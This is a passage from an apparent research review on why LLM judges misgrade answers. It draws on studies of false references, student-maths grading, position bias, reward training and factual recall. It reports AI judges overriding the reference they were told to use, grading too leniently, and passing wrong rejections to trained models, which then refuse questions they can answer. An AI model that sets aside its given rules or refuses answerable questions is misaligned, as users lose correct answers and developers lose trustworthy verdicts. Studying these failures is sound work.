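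To see why reasoning sometimes made GPT-4o's judgments worse, Lee and colleagues read 50 cases it had judged correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it. In all 50, GPT-4o's written reasoning relied on knowledge that contradicted the reference. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated the incorrect name, and that the right answer was Shere Khan. It then marked the answer wrong. Because the researchers chose only cases where GPT-4o went wrong with reasoning, the sample shows how reasoning can cause these errors but not how often it does.

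Longer reasoning would have to bring up the countersign here, which is the instruction that the reference determines which answers are correct. GPT-4o's bullet points instead added support for the competing rule. On NQ-Open, the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B accepted 98 per cent of matching answers, while the ordinary version accepted 51 per cent. The thinking version may have done better because it returned to the instruction more often in its longer analysis.

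But the thinking version is a separate model with different training, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the difference. It was also slightly worse than the ordinary version at rejecting true answers that contradicted the reference. A better test would vary how long one thinking model reasons about the same answers, then check whether the instruction appears in its reasoning for the answers it judges correctly only with longer reasoning.

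### Rule-based mistake or capture?

These errors could instead be slips. Like Norman's driver who missed his turn for the fish store, a judge might start comparing an answer with the reference, then slide into the more familiar task of deciding whether the answer is true. Both tasks use the same question and answer, and capture errors tend to happen when tasks overlap in this way. Telling GPT-4o to ignore outside knowledge cut its gap on random swaps by 30 to 40 per cent, much as a note on the dashboard might help the driver. However, that instruction would also help a judge that had misunderstood its task.

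GPT-4o's written reasoning suggests that its error was not a slip, because its verdict on Mowgli's enemy follows from that reasoning. A vote over several runs would also have changed few verdicts of this kind. But a habit can cause the same slip on every run, so stable verdicts alone don't rule out a slip.

A developer could ask the judge, before it sees the answer, to write down which answer it is going to accept, and then compare this with the verdict:

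- If the judge writes "Bing Russell" and then rejects that answer without giving a reason, it has slipped.
- If it writes "Shere Khan", its plan was wrong from the start, and the error is a mistake.
- If it writes "Bing Russell" and then argues that the reference can't be right, it has let a stronger rule overrule the one it was given.

The Mowgli transcript belongs with the last case, since GPT-4o registered the reference's content and dismissed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much the same in Wang's poker study when it restated the betting rule and then decided against it. Where the judges wrote out their reasoning, their errors are better described as rule-based mistakes, though they border on violations. Most of the judges returned only a single letter, so the type of error they made remains unclear.

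### Naming an error and forgiving it

Judges can also apply a wrong rule after correctly identifying what is wrong with an answer. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 exam problems. Experts and four AI judges marked the answers with the same step-by-step rubric, and the AI judges wrote out their analysis before marking.

The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave the expert's exact score on 37.9 per cent of the answers and was at least two points out on 26.3 per cent. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave the exact score on 25.9 per cent and was at least two points out on 48.7 per cent. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two human scores agreed exactly on 82 per cent and never differed by two points or more. Ambiguity in the rubric can therefore explain only a small part of the judges' errors.

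One student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove several things about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and worked with the wrong function from then on. The expert gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the substitution a "major error" but gave 11. It justified most of those marks by error carried forward, the principle that a student who makes one mistake still gets credit for later steps that follow correctly from it.

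Many teachers use this principle, and it is usually fair. A student who adds two numbers wrongly and then does everything else right has shown most of what the exam tests. Here, however, the error changed the function that the rest of the proof was about, and the expert's rubric treated the error as invalidating those parts. Gemini applied the principle even though it identified that the wrong function happened to share its minimum with the right one. That coincidence was a countersign that could have indicated the later steps worked by luck.

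Another student had to show that a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The student checked only the first three terms, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both errors and deducted one mark for the first. It gave the answer 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5. Mao and colleagues conclude from such cases that the judge had less trouble detecting errors than deciding how many marks to deduct for them.

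These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common the pattern is. A broader review covered the 64 answers on which Gemini was at least two points out. In 26 of them the disagreement was over how severely to penalise a calculation or copying error, in 20 over gaps in the logic, and in 18 over skipped steps or unusual presentation. Gemini was typically too lenient in the first two groups.

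Gemini might instead have lacked information about how strictly this school marks. Its errors would then be knowledge-based mistakes, and some marked examples should help. Mao and colleagues gave the judges two marked answers to the same problem, but Gemini and Qwen 3.5 Plus still matched the expert less than 40 per cent of the time. This result is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because two examples may not include the kind of error for which the judge has to deduct marks.

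More deliberation did not help either. The table shows how often scores matched the expert's exactly, and how often they were off by at least two points, when Mao and colleagues changed the marking procedure.

| Procedure | Exact match | At least two points out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| Continue the student's unclear reasoning before scoring | 36.6% | 33.9% |
| Verify the work in a separate phase first | 35.3% | 34.8% |
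| Vote among several agents | 38.8% | 31.2% |

The rise from 28.7 to 34.8 per cent is about 14 more answers out of 224, so it is not strong evidence that verification does harm. But the results are what one would expect if the judge were applying a wrong rule. Verification helps to find errors, and in the illustrative cases Gemini had already found them. Asking the judge to continue a student's reasoning encourages it to fill in missing steps charitably, as it already tended to do. In another published case, Gemini gave full marks for a triangle problem because it took the student's mention of the law of cosines to imply the missing algebra.

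Mao and colleagues favour the explanation that student reasoning is unfamiliar to the judges. All four judges agreed with experts more often on solutions written by language models, where Gemini's rate of exact matches rose to 67.6 per cent. The researchers also found that, in incorrect passages, a smaller model could predict students' next steps far less well than those of language models. Unfamiliarity may well cause some of the errors, but it fits the illustrative cases poorly, because a judge that couldn't follow a student's reasoning would have trouble identifying where it went wrong. Students may also leave out more steps than models do, which would give a lenient judge more gaps to overlook.

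### Length, position and other surface cues

The rules in both experiments are arguably good ones. Other rules rely on features that are at best loosely related to quality. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges favoured answers that were longer, neatly formatted, free of expressions of doubt, or written by the judges themselves or closely related models. These preferences resemble the teacher's assumption that a long proof is a careful one. A longer answer often contains more of what the question asked for, so the rule works often enough to persist, but it fails when the extra length is padding.

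A preference for whichever of two answers comes first would be harder to defend, since order usually has nothing to do with quality. A developer can test for it by swapping the answers. If the judge chooses the first answer both times, its verdicts conflict, which shows that its preference depends on position. Unless the answers are equally good, one verdict is wrong. Repeating the comparison in the same order would not reveal this, and a majority vote over the repeats would still favor the first answer.

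In theory, longer reasoning should help more with some of these cues than with others. A judge that goes through a long answer point by point may write that the last three paragraphs repeat the first, which is a countersign to the rule that longer is better. Nothing in the text of two answers is a countersign to a rule that favors one position, although a judge that assesses each answer separately before comparing them has less need of such a rule. The thinking judges' success with false references doesn't show whether they resist these cues, because those references conflicted with facts the judges had stored.

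A more direct test of whether a surface feature misleads a model is to change the feature and keep the content. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, did this with five small models that solved school mathematics problems. When a model got a question wrong, they had a language model rewrite the question in the sentence structure of a similar one that the first model had got right. On one dataset, this raised the overall accuracy of a Llama model from 75.4 to 83.3 per cent and that of a Mistral model from 48.3 to 59.7 per cent. Williamson and colleagues compare the errors to rule-based overgeneralisation in human learners, who apply a valid procedure to a problem it doesn't suit.

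The reported gains may overstate the effect, because the researchers rewrote only the questions that a model had failed. The model could get some of these right by luck on the second attempt, but it wasn't retested on the questions it had already answered correctly. The rewriting may also have made some questions clearer. The study also tested models on solving problems rather than judging solutions.

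Mao and colleagues tried a similar change with a judge and got a different result. They took 72 student answers on which the judge had been at least two points out, and had a model rewrite them in a standard format without changing the logic. The judge was still at least two points out on 88.9 per cent of the rewritten answers. Because the sample contained only failures, a few scores might have improved by chance. Untidy presentation therefore seems to explain little of this judge's trouble with student work, which again suggests that the problem is its rule for how many points to deduct for an error.

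### What a trained model inherits from its judge

Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, so a judge's wrong rule can affect another model long after the verdict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a judge's errors a model picks up and repeats on questions it never saw in training. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if it didn't, while "I don't know" earned half a point. Answering therefore had the higher expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. They did 814 training runs with different graders, each using 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

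Most of the graders were language models about the same size as the trained models. They estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. A judge that accepted every answer it rated above 0.5 rewarded many wrong answers, and the trained model never learned to withhold answers. Yue and Vance therefore also used stricter thresholds, including one at which a judge accepted only 35 per cent of the answers the model gave before training.

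At that threshold, the judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. Llama correctly answered 12 training questions about former capitals, and one judge rejected 11 of those answers. Llama was later tested on other former capitals, which it had known before training but which had not appeared in training. It answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of them, yet still named nearly all the present-day capitals it knew. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94 per cent of the former capitals it had refused to name, so it had not forgotten them.

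To check that the 12 verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another strict judge. They then changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The table shows the share of known former capitals that each model refused on new questions.

| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
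| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The first row shows that some of these answers are lost with a strict grader even if it accepts all 12. The effect was clearer with a more lenient list of verdicts, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused 5 per cent of the former capitals when the list accepted all 12 answers and 90 per cent when it rejected them.

A judge's errors about single answers hardly carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges would have, because the model had memorised answers that this judge rewarded. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35 per cent of wrong answers, with no pattern that a model could learn. Models trained with this grader gave many of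 the rewarded answers on training questions, but on new questions the grader would have rewarded their wrong answers no more often than chance.

A judge's correct knowledge of single answers also carried over very little to new questions. Even graders that knew the answers improved only about one in a hundred of the model's answers to new questions. The form of an answer did carry over, since a model can apply a form to any question. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In one extreme case, a smaller model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

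Yue and Vance do not use Reason's types, but the distinction matters to their work. A trained model can generalise from a rule-based mistake, because the error follows a visible feature of the question, but not from slips scattered at random. Two judges with the same error rate could therefore do very different damage, and the usual measures would not show the difference. Models trained with the judges refused to answer about as many questions they knew the answer to overall as models trained with a grader that rejected answers at random, but they refused different kinds of question.

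Errors still do harm when they are scattered. The answer key for one dataset accepted only exact wordings, so it rejected over a third of the right answers, across all kinds of question. Trained with this answer key, Llama learned to refuse 70 per cent of new questions, and in four of six runs Qwen ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

The judges' doubts about former states do not seem to come mainly from ignorance. On another dataset, Yue and Vance asked one of the judges the questions directly, and it correctly answered between two-thirds and four-fifths of those on which it had rejected a correct answer. The judge could also reject an answer even when its opinion was right. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, and rejected it only because the threshold was about 0.98. The developers' threshold turned the judge's mild doubt about a kind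 of question into a firm rule.

Majority voting did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. A majority of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the trained models then refused 85 per cent (Qwen) and 95 per cent (Llama) of the questions about former capitals. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no such refusals, and neither did one of the small judges when it could see the reference and used its ordinary threshold.

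The study covers only short factual questions and small models, and a penalty in the training kept those models close to their original behaviour. Each combination of judge and model had two to six runs, and some results varied widely between runs. The researchers wrote the list of former capitals after noticing the judges' doubts in the training data, but before testing any model on the list. They found the same effect for questions about which country a place is in. On those questions, Llama models trained with the judges refused 83 per cent of the answers that Llama had been sure of, compared with 42 per cent after training with equally strict random rejections. The effects were weaker in three smaller models.

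Yue and Vance also tried to extend the work to open-ended requests, some harmless and some harmful. The judges' wrong rejections were not concentrated in any category, so the task couldn't show whether such a pattern would spread. In the main experiments, the small judges gave their probabilities without writing out their reasoning. A judge that first wrote down facts about the Roman Republic might have accepted "Rome" or produced more reasons for doubt, as GPT-4o did when it explained its verdict on Bing Russell.

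## What happens when an AI evaluator does not know enough?

An evaluator may never have stored a fact it needs, or may have stored it but fail to recall it. If longer thinking mainly helps with recall, as predicted, a developer needs to know which problem an evaluator has. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer factual questions rather than grade answers.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

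Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this distinction in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They asked three small models each trivia question six times. If the right answer never appeared, they counted the model as lacking the knowledge. If it appeared every time, they counted the model as having the knowledge, then changed the prompt to see whether the model would answer wrongly. They left out questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time.

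The models gave wrong answers to 4 to 24 per cent of the questions they knew, depending on the prompt. They made some errors even when instructed to be factual and precise. Under this instruction, a Gemma model called a solid with five flat faces a pentagon, although it had previously given the right answer, pentahedron. Errors were most common when the prompt began with three other questions, each with a false answer. An AI evaluator also reads false answers before it gives a verdict, and they might mislead it in a similar way. However, it is instructed to check those answers, whereas these prompts presented false answers as examples to follow.

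Simhi and colleagues then told the models to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the errors on questions classed as known, but only 1 to 3 per cent on questions classed as unknown. The classification partly explains the contrast, because the known group contains only questions that a model had already answered correctly six times out of six. Almost any change of prompt might restore some of those answers. A model may also have stored a fact even if it failed the question six times.

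### Stored facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues used a more generous test of storage, which gives the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to each fact. One passage is about Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of another band, Friends Again. There are ten questions about each of the 2,150 facts:

- Two questions test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model completes the passage, which breaks off just before Paterson's name. In the other, it reads the passage and answers a question about who the bassist was.
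- Four questions test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two ask, in different words, which bassist formed Love and Money with the three others. The other two are reverse questions, which ask for the band that Paterson formed with them.
- The last four are multiple-choice versions of the previous four.

Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times. Let g(q) be the share of its answers to question q that were right, leaving out answers that were only partly right or that the grader couldn't assess. The definitions are then:

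encoded (stored): g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two storage questions

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions

The models answered the storage questions without thinking, so that they couldn't work out the answer from other facts. They answered the knowledge questions both with and without thinking. Each fact can therefore have one of five profiles, and the table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the models.

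| Profile | Stored? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 43.5 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
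| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Thinking recovered 58 per cent of the stored facts that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't recall directly, and 64 per cent of those that GPT-5 couldn't. It recovered a far smaller share of the facts that a model had not stored. Calderon and colleagues give this share as 5 to 20 per cent in one place and 5 to 15 per cent in another, but the wider range seems right, since their figures for GPT-5 mini work out at about 19 per cent. For the strongest models, the percentages for unstored facts are based on very few facts. GPT-5 had failed to store only about 100, and thinking recovered about 17 of them. GPT-5 may have inferred those answers from other facts or guessed them, or the test may have missed that the facts were stored.

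The profiles probably overstate how often an evaluator would fail to recall a fact, because a model has to answer two direct and two reverse questions to count as knowing it, and an evaluator usually needs a fact in only one direction at a time. Without thinking, GPT-5 could answer both direct questions for 83 per cent of its stored facts and both reverse questions for 74 per cent, but all four for only 65 per cent.

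Wikipedia is an easy source, though, because developers almost always train models on it. A model is more likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia than a company's internal rules or last month's news. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-viewed fifth. But without thinking, it could recall only 63 per cent of the stored facts from the obscure pages, compared with 85 per cent from the popular ones. Thinking raised these figures by 20 and 11 percentage points. If evaluators behave similarly, thinking should help them most with work on obscure topics that their training data covered.

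A larger model doesn't necessarily recall more of what it has stored. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent of facts, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. Thinking recovered only about a fifth of the facts the largest Gemma model had failed to recall. The Gemma models aren't built to think and only reason step by step when the prompt asks them to. This prompt made most of them more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to get nearly all eight right. The models built to think improved on both measures. Calderon and colleagues therefore suspect the benefit depends on training and not just on writing more, although the models also differ in other ways.

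### How thinking helps a model recall a fact

It isn't obvious why thinking would help a model recall a single fact, since there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* tested two explanations: extra computation and priming by related facts.

To test whether extra computation helps regardless of what a model writes, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with the repeated sentence. On EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates, it rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved as the repeated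 text grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

When the researchers drew many answers to each question and counted the question as answered if any was right, the meaningless text never did as well as real reasoning. The difference may be small for single answers. Elsewhere in the paper, real reasoning is 27.9 per cent accurate on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 per cent accurate on EntityQuestions. If these figures are comparable, extra computation alone accounts for most of the gain.

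An evaluator's verdict could therefore improve with longer reasoning even if nothing in the reasoning explains the improvement. In one example, Gemini gave the wrong year for the chemist Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the right year, 2018, after reasoning that only restated the question and planned a search it couldn't carry out, and also after the meaningless text. In a case like this, a developer couldn't learn from the transcript why thinking helped.

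A question about the tenth king of Nepal gives an example of priming. Without reasoning, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. To separate the effect of the facts from that of the extra text, the researchers extracted the facts from Gemini's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and asked the question again with the rest in the prompt and reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, while meaningless text of similar length did considerably worse.

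The model may also invent some of the related facts. The researchers used a search tool to check the facts in 100 runs per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4 per cent of runs whose facts were all correct and in 26.4 per cent of runs with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers. Among runs on the same question, those with a false fact still did worse, but the difference seems to have been smaller. Even then, the false fact may not have caused the wrong answer, since a run that starts badly may produce both.

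In a simulation, keeping only the runs that mentioned facts and got them all right raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent. A developer could select an evaluator's runs in the same way, but would need a search tool to check the facts, so this would involve more than extra deliberation.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) suggests that models could make better use of reasoning when recalling facts. When three models were stopped from reasoning, the share of trivia and search questions they answered correctly fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Telling four models that already reason by default to "think step by step" raised the share by an average of 0.8 points, but slightly lowered three of the models' scores on mathematics problems. Ma and Hewitt infer that training on mathematics and programming has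 not taught models to search their own knowledge as well as they could.

They then rewarded one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score on new questions from the same set rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent, while the average length of its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. The trained model often reached the right answer earlier instead of reasoning more deeply. On the much harder SimpleQA questions, its score did not rise significantly, going from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent. This would make sense if a model of this size hasn't stored most of the facts needed to answer those questions.

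### When more thinking stops helping

Zhao and colleagues seem to contradict these results, since they found that more thinking did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce wrong answers in 14 reasoning models. For example, o4-mini wrote over eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed on any of three sets of factual questions. GPT-5 improved by 3 to 5 percentage points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, a set of questions that often require combining several facts, but did not improve further at high effort. The Gemini 2.5 models did better with a higher limit on reasoning length, mainly because a very low limit cut off their reasoning before they had finished.

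These experiments compared some thinking with more thinking, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with none. Zhao and colleagues also compared thinking with none in an appendix, where thinking often helped. The table gives their SimpleQA results for models with no thinking and with a small amount. The share of declined questions is 100% minus the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right: without → with | Wrong: without → with | Declined: without → with |
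|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |

The two sets of results therefore mostly agree. A few hundred tokens of thinking can help a model recall facts it has stored, and further thinking adds little. Qwen3-8B gained nothing in accuracy, perhaps because it had stored few of these facts. The decline in *Thinking to Recall* after about 2,000 tokens of meaningless text is also consistent with this pattern, though that test removed the content of the reasoning.

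Accuracy alone can still give the wrong impression of what thinking did. GPT-5 was right on 45 per cent of the questions it attempted without thinking and 74 per cent with it, so thinking probably helped it recall more. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 30 per cent of its attempts without thinking and 32 per cent with it, so its accuracy rose mainly because it attempted more questions. An evaluator that must return a verdict on every answer couldn't gain accuracy this way.

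Declining to answer also explains most of the benefit of voting. When Zhao and colleagues took the majority of 15 answers instead of one, o3-mini's accuracy did not change and GPT-5 mini's rose by at most about 1 percentage point. All five models tested gave fewer wrong answers, but usually because the majority response was "I don't know". On SimpleQA, "I don't know" replaced 74 per cent of the wrong answers that voting removed from GPT-5 mini's results. A developer could get a similar benefit from an evaluator by sending scripts with split votes to a person. Split votes would indicate which verdicts to distrust, but the evaluator would be no better at judging those scripts.

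More thinking did help when a model could look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which require hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and reduced wrong answers from 16.6 to 8.0 per cent. Without one, its accuracy stayed the same even with nearly 20 times as much reasoning, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. Part of the benefit with search probably came from running more searches, so the comparison doesn't show how much thinking would help if the model already had the evidence it needed.

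### Is recognising an answer easier than producing it?

Seeing the student's answer may help an evaluator recognise a fact that it couldn't recall. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, reverse questions were harder than direct ones only when the models had to produce the answer. When the models chose from four options instead, nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions. A model may therefore fail to name the band that Paterson formed but recognise "Love and Money" when it sees it.

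One possible reason is that the answer provides another way to reach the fact. An evaluator that can't recall the band from Paterson's name can try to recall who played bass in Love and Money, which is the direction in which Wikipedia presents the fact. If the student wrote "Deacon Blue" instead, the evaluator could try to recall that band's members and find that Paterson isn't among them.

But choosing between options is easier than grading a single answer. A multiple-choice question always includes the right answer, so a model can find it by eliminating the others, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. An evaluator that sees only "Deacon Blue" doesn't know whether a better answer exists. If it knows little about the band, the name may just sound plausible. Recognition may therefore help evaluators accept right answers more than it helps them reject wrong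 ones. Pairwise comparison is closer to multiple choice, but both answers may be wrong.

A verdict also requires less information than an answer. Zhao and colleagues turn their argument about missing facts into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely answers and the model contains an amount I of information about the right one, then

P(wrong answer) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For someone's birthday, m is 365. By this formula, a model with no information about the birthday must be wrong at least 88 per cent of the time, and its actual error rate is higher. When an evaluator chooses between two equally likely verdicts, m is 2 and the formula's minimum error rate is zero, even though an evaluator with no information would be wrong half the time.

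Partial knowledge is also more useful for judging an answer than for producing one. Suppose an evaluator recalls only that the person was born in the summer. It would rarely name the right birthday, but it could reject any date in the other nine months. The detail would be less useful against a wrong date in July. Longer thinking might bring back a detail like this even if it never brings back the date.

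### Judges with and without the facts

A judge with a reliable reference answer may need to know very little about the subject. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade their models' answers against references, and only two of the 300 grades they checked differed from people's. GPT-4o mini probably couldn't have answered many of the questions itself, since even GPT-5 mini got no more than about a fifth of the SimpleQA questions right in the table above. But some of the 300 answers must have been easy to grade, such as those where the model declined to answer. A judge's stored knowledge can also override the reference, as Lee and colleagues showed by giving judges false references.

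When references are incomplete or out of date, a judge needs facts from elsewhere. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators found factually correct but a dataset had marked wrong because they didn't match its references. On a scale from 0 to 1, these answers received average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 from judges that had only the references, and 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that also had facts retrieved from outside sources.

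The judges with only references may have known that an answer was right and rejected it because they were instructed to follow the reference. In an earlier sample of 624 answers, a judge of this kind wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted only 5, mostly because the references were incomplete.

Feng and colleagues then built a grader called FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise consults a note based on Wikipedia. If the note isn't enough to decide whether the answer is right, the judge uses its own knowledge. Even if the judge is confident that the answer is right, the answer gets only 0.75 instead of 1 for this part of the score.

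The results below compare FactForm with three judges that saw only the references, using the same model with thinking switched on. They cover 384 new answers that annotators could classify as correct or incorrect. Each figure is an average on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Grader | Marks wrongly withheld from correct answers | Marks wrongly given to incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
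| Reference only, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| Reference only, direct score | 0.169 | 0.062 |
| Reference only, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

FactForm withheld about half as many marks from correct answers as the other judges, but it was no better at rejecting incorrect ones. It also used a different marking procedure, so the retrieved facts may not account for the whole improvement. Thinking did not make up for gaps in the references, at least for judges told to rely on those references.

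In the same project, earlier graders could mark an answer "cannot judge". Between 79 and 89 per cent of the answers they marked this way were correct, so a developer who counted them as fails would mostly penalise correct answers. This may not hold for other collections of answers, especially if more of them are wrong.

A judge without a reference has to rely on what it can recall or recognise. Yue and Vance's small judges either accepted many wrong answers or, with a stricter threshold, rejected right ones. This happened even on questions that one of the judges could usually answer itself. A judge can therefore reject an answer that it could have produced.

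Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues sorted their items by whether the judge could answer the question itself, so their results don't measure how much less accurate the judge is on questions it can't answer. A developer could use the profiles that Calderon and colleagues developed to find out which facts a judge has stored and which it can recall, then have it grade right and wrong answers about each group without a reference, both with and without thinking. If the judge is worse at rejecting wrong answers than at recognising right ones, it should give too much credit on facts it hasn't stored, and thinking should correct excess credit mainly on facts it has stored but can't recall directly.

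## Does measured judging accuracy follow the predictions?

Testing the predictions requires a judge that marks the same work with more and with less thinking, and a set of correct verdicts to compare its verdicts with. Several studies have both, but they sort the work by subject rather than by the cause of the judge's errors, and subject is only a rough guide to cause. A judge can usually check a calculation using only the prompt, so an error there may come from faulty reasoning, while a verdict on a medical answer may depend on a fact the judge doesn't know. None of these studies uses Reason's types, so any link between their subjects and his types is an interpretation.

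### The same judge with thinking on and off

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested three Qwen3 models as judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models can answer with or without thinking at length first, so each was tested both ways with the same weights. Each judge chose the better of two responses to a prompt, using three collections of pairs with a known winner. Thinking raised overall accuracy from 70.0 to 78.4 per cent for the smallest model, from 82.0 to 86.5 per cent for the middle one and from 82.2 to 87.9 per cent for the largest. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming and small for questions of safety and knowledge, where thinking sometimes lowered accuracy. The judges without thinking also wrote a short explanation before their verdict, so the experiment compares a long analysis with a short one.

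*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the two smaller models and an even smaller one on RewardBench, one of the same three collections, showing each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of the model with 4 billion parameters. The Reasoning category consists of mathematics and programming, and Chat Hard of comparisons in which the better response is hard to spot.

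| Condition | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| No thinking, several verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| No thinking, with a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| No thinking, with another model's answer as a reference | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

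The 19-point gain in Reasoning fits the taxonomy's prediction if the judge had the facts but reasoned badly from them. But some of these errors may have come from a wrong rule. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, the verdict depends on how many factors of 7 there are in 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 50. There are eight, one from each of the seven multiples of 7 and an extra one from 49. One response missed the extra 7. Without thinking, the judge preferred that response because its explanation was more detailed. With thinking, it did the count itself and chose the other response. The count was a countersign to the rule that a more detailed answer is better.

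Combining several verdicts tripled the computation and raised accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.6 points. If every comparison in Reasoning had carried the same independent risk of error, a majority of three would have reduced the error rate from 22.9 to about 13 per cent, but it fell only to 22.2 per cent. Most of the judge's errors therefore seem to have recurred from run to run, as errors from wrong rules or consistently faulty reasoning would, and few can have been random slips.

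In Safety, a rubric helped three times as much as thinking did. The judge has to decide, for example, whether a response should have refused a request, and Jayarao and colleagues point out that this depends on a policy. Their rubrics define a proper refusal and penalise refusing harmless requests. A judge can't work out someone else's policy by thinking longer, so lacking the policy is like lacking a fact. However, the rubric may also have replaced a bad rule that the judge already had.

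Jayarao and colleagues also changed features that shouldn't affect a verdict and measured how often the same model kept its choice. When they lengthened the worse response, consistency was 73.9 per cent without thinking and 83.5 per cent with it. When they swapped the order of the responses, it was 83.4 per cent without thinking and 91.3 per cent with it. The second gain is more surprising, because the text contains no countersign to a preference for the first response. Most of that gain came from the Reasoning category, where consistency rose from 76.4 to 96.4 per cent, while in the Chat category it stayed at 95.3 per cent. The judge probably falls back on position when it can't tell which response is right, and no longer does so once it has checked the mathematics. If so, thinking can remove a wrong rule's effect without finding any evidence against the rule.

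### When the judge has the right answer in front of it

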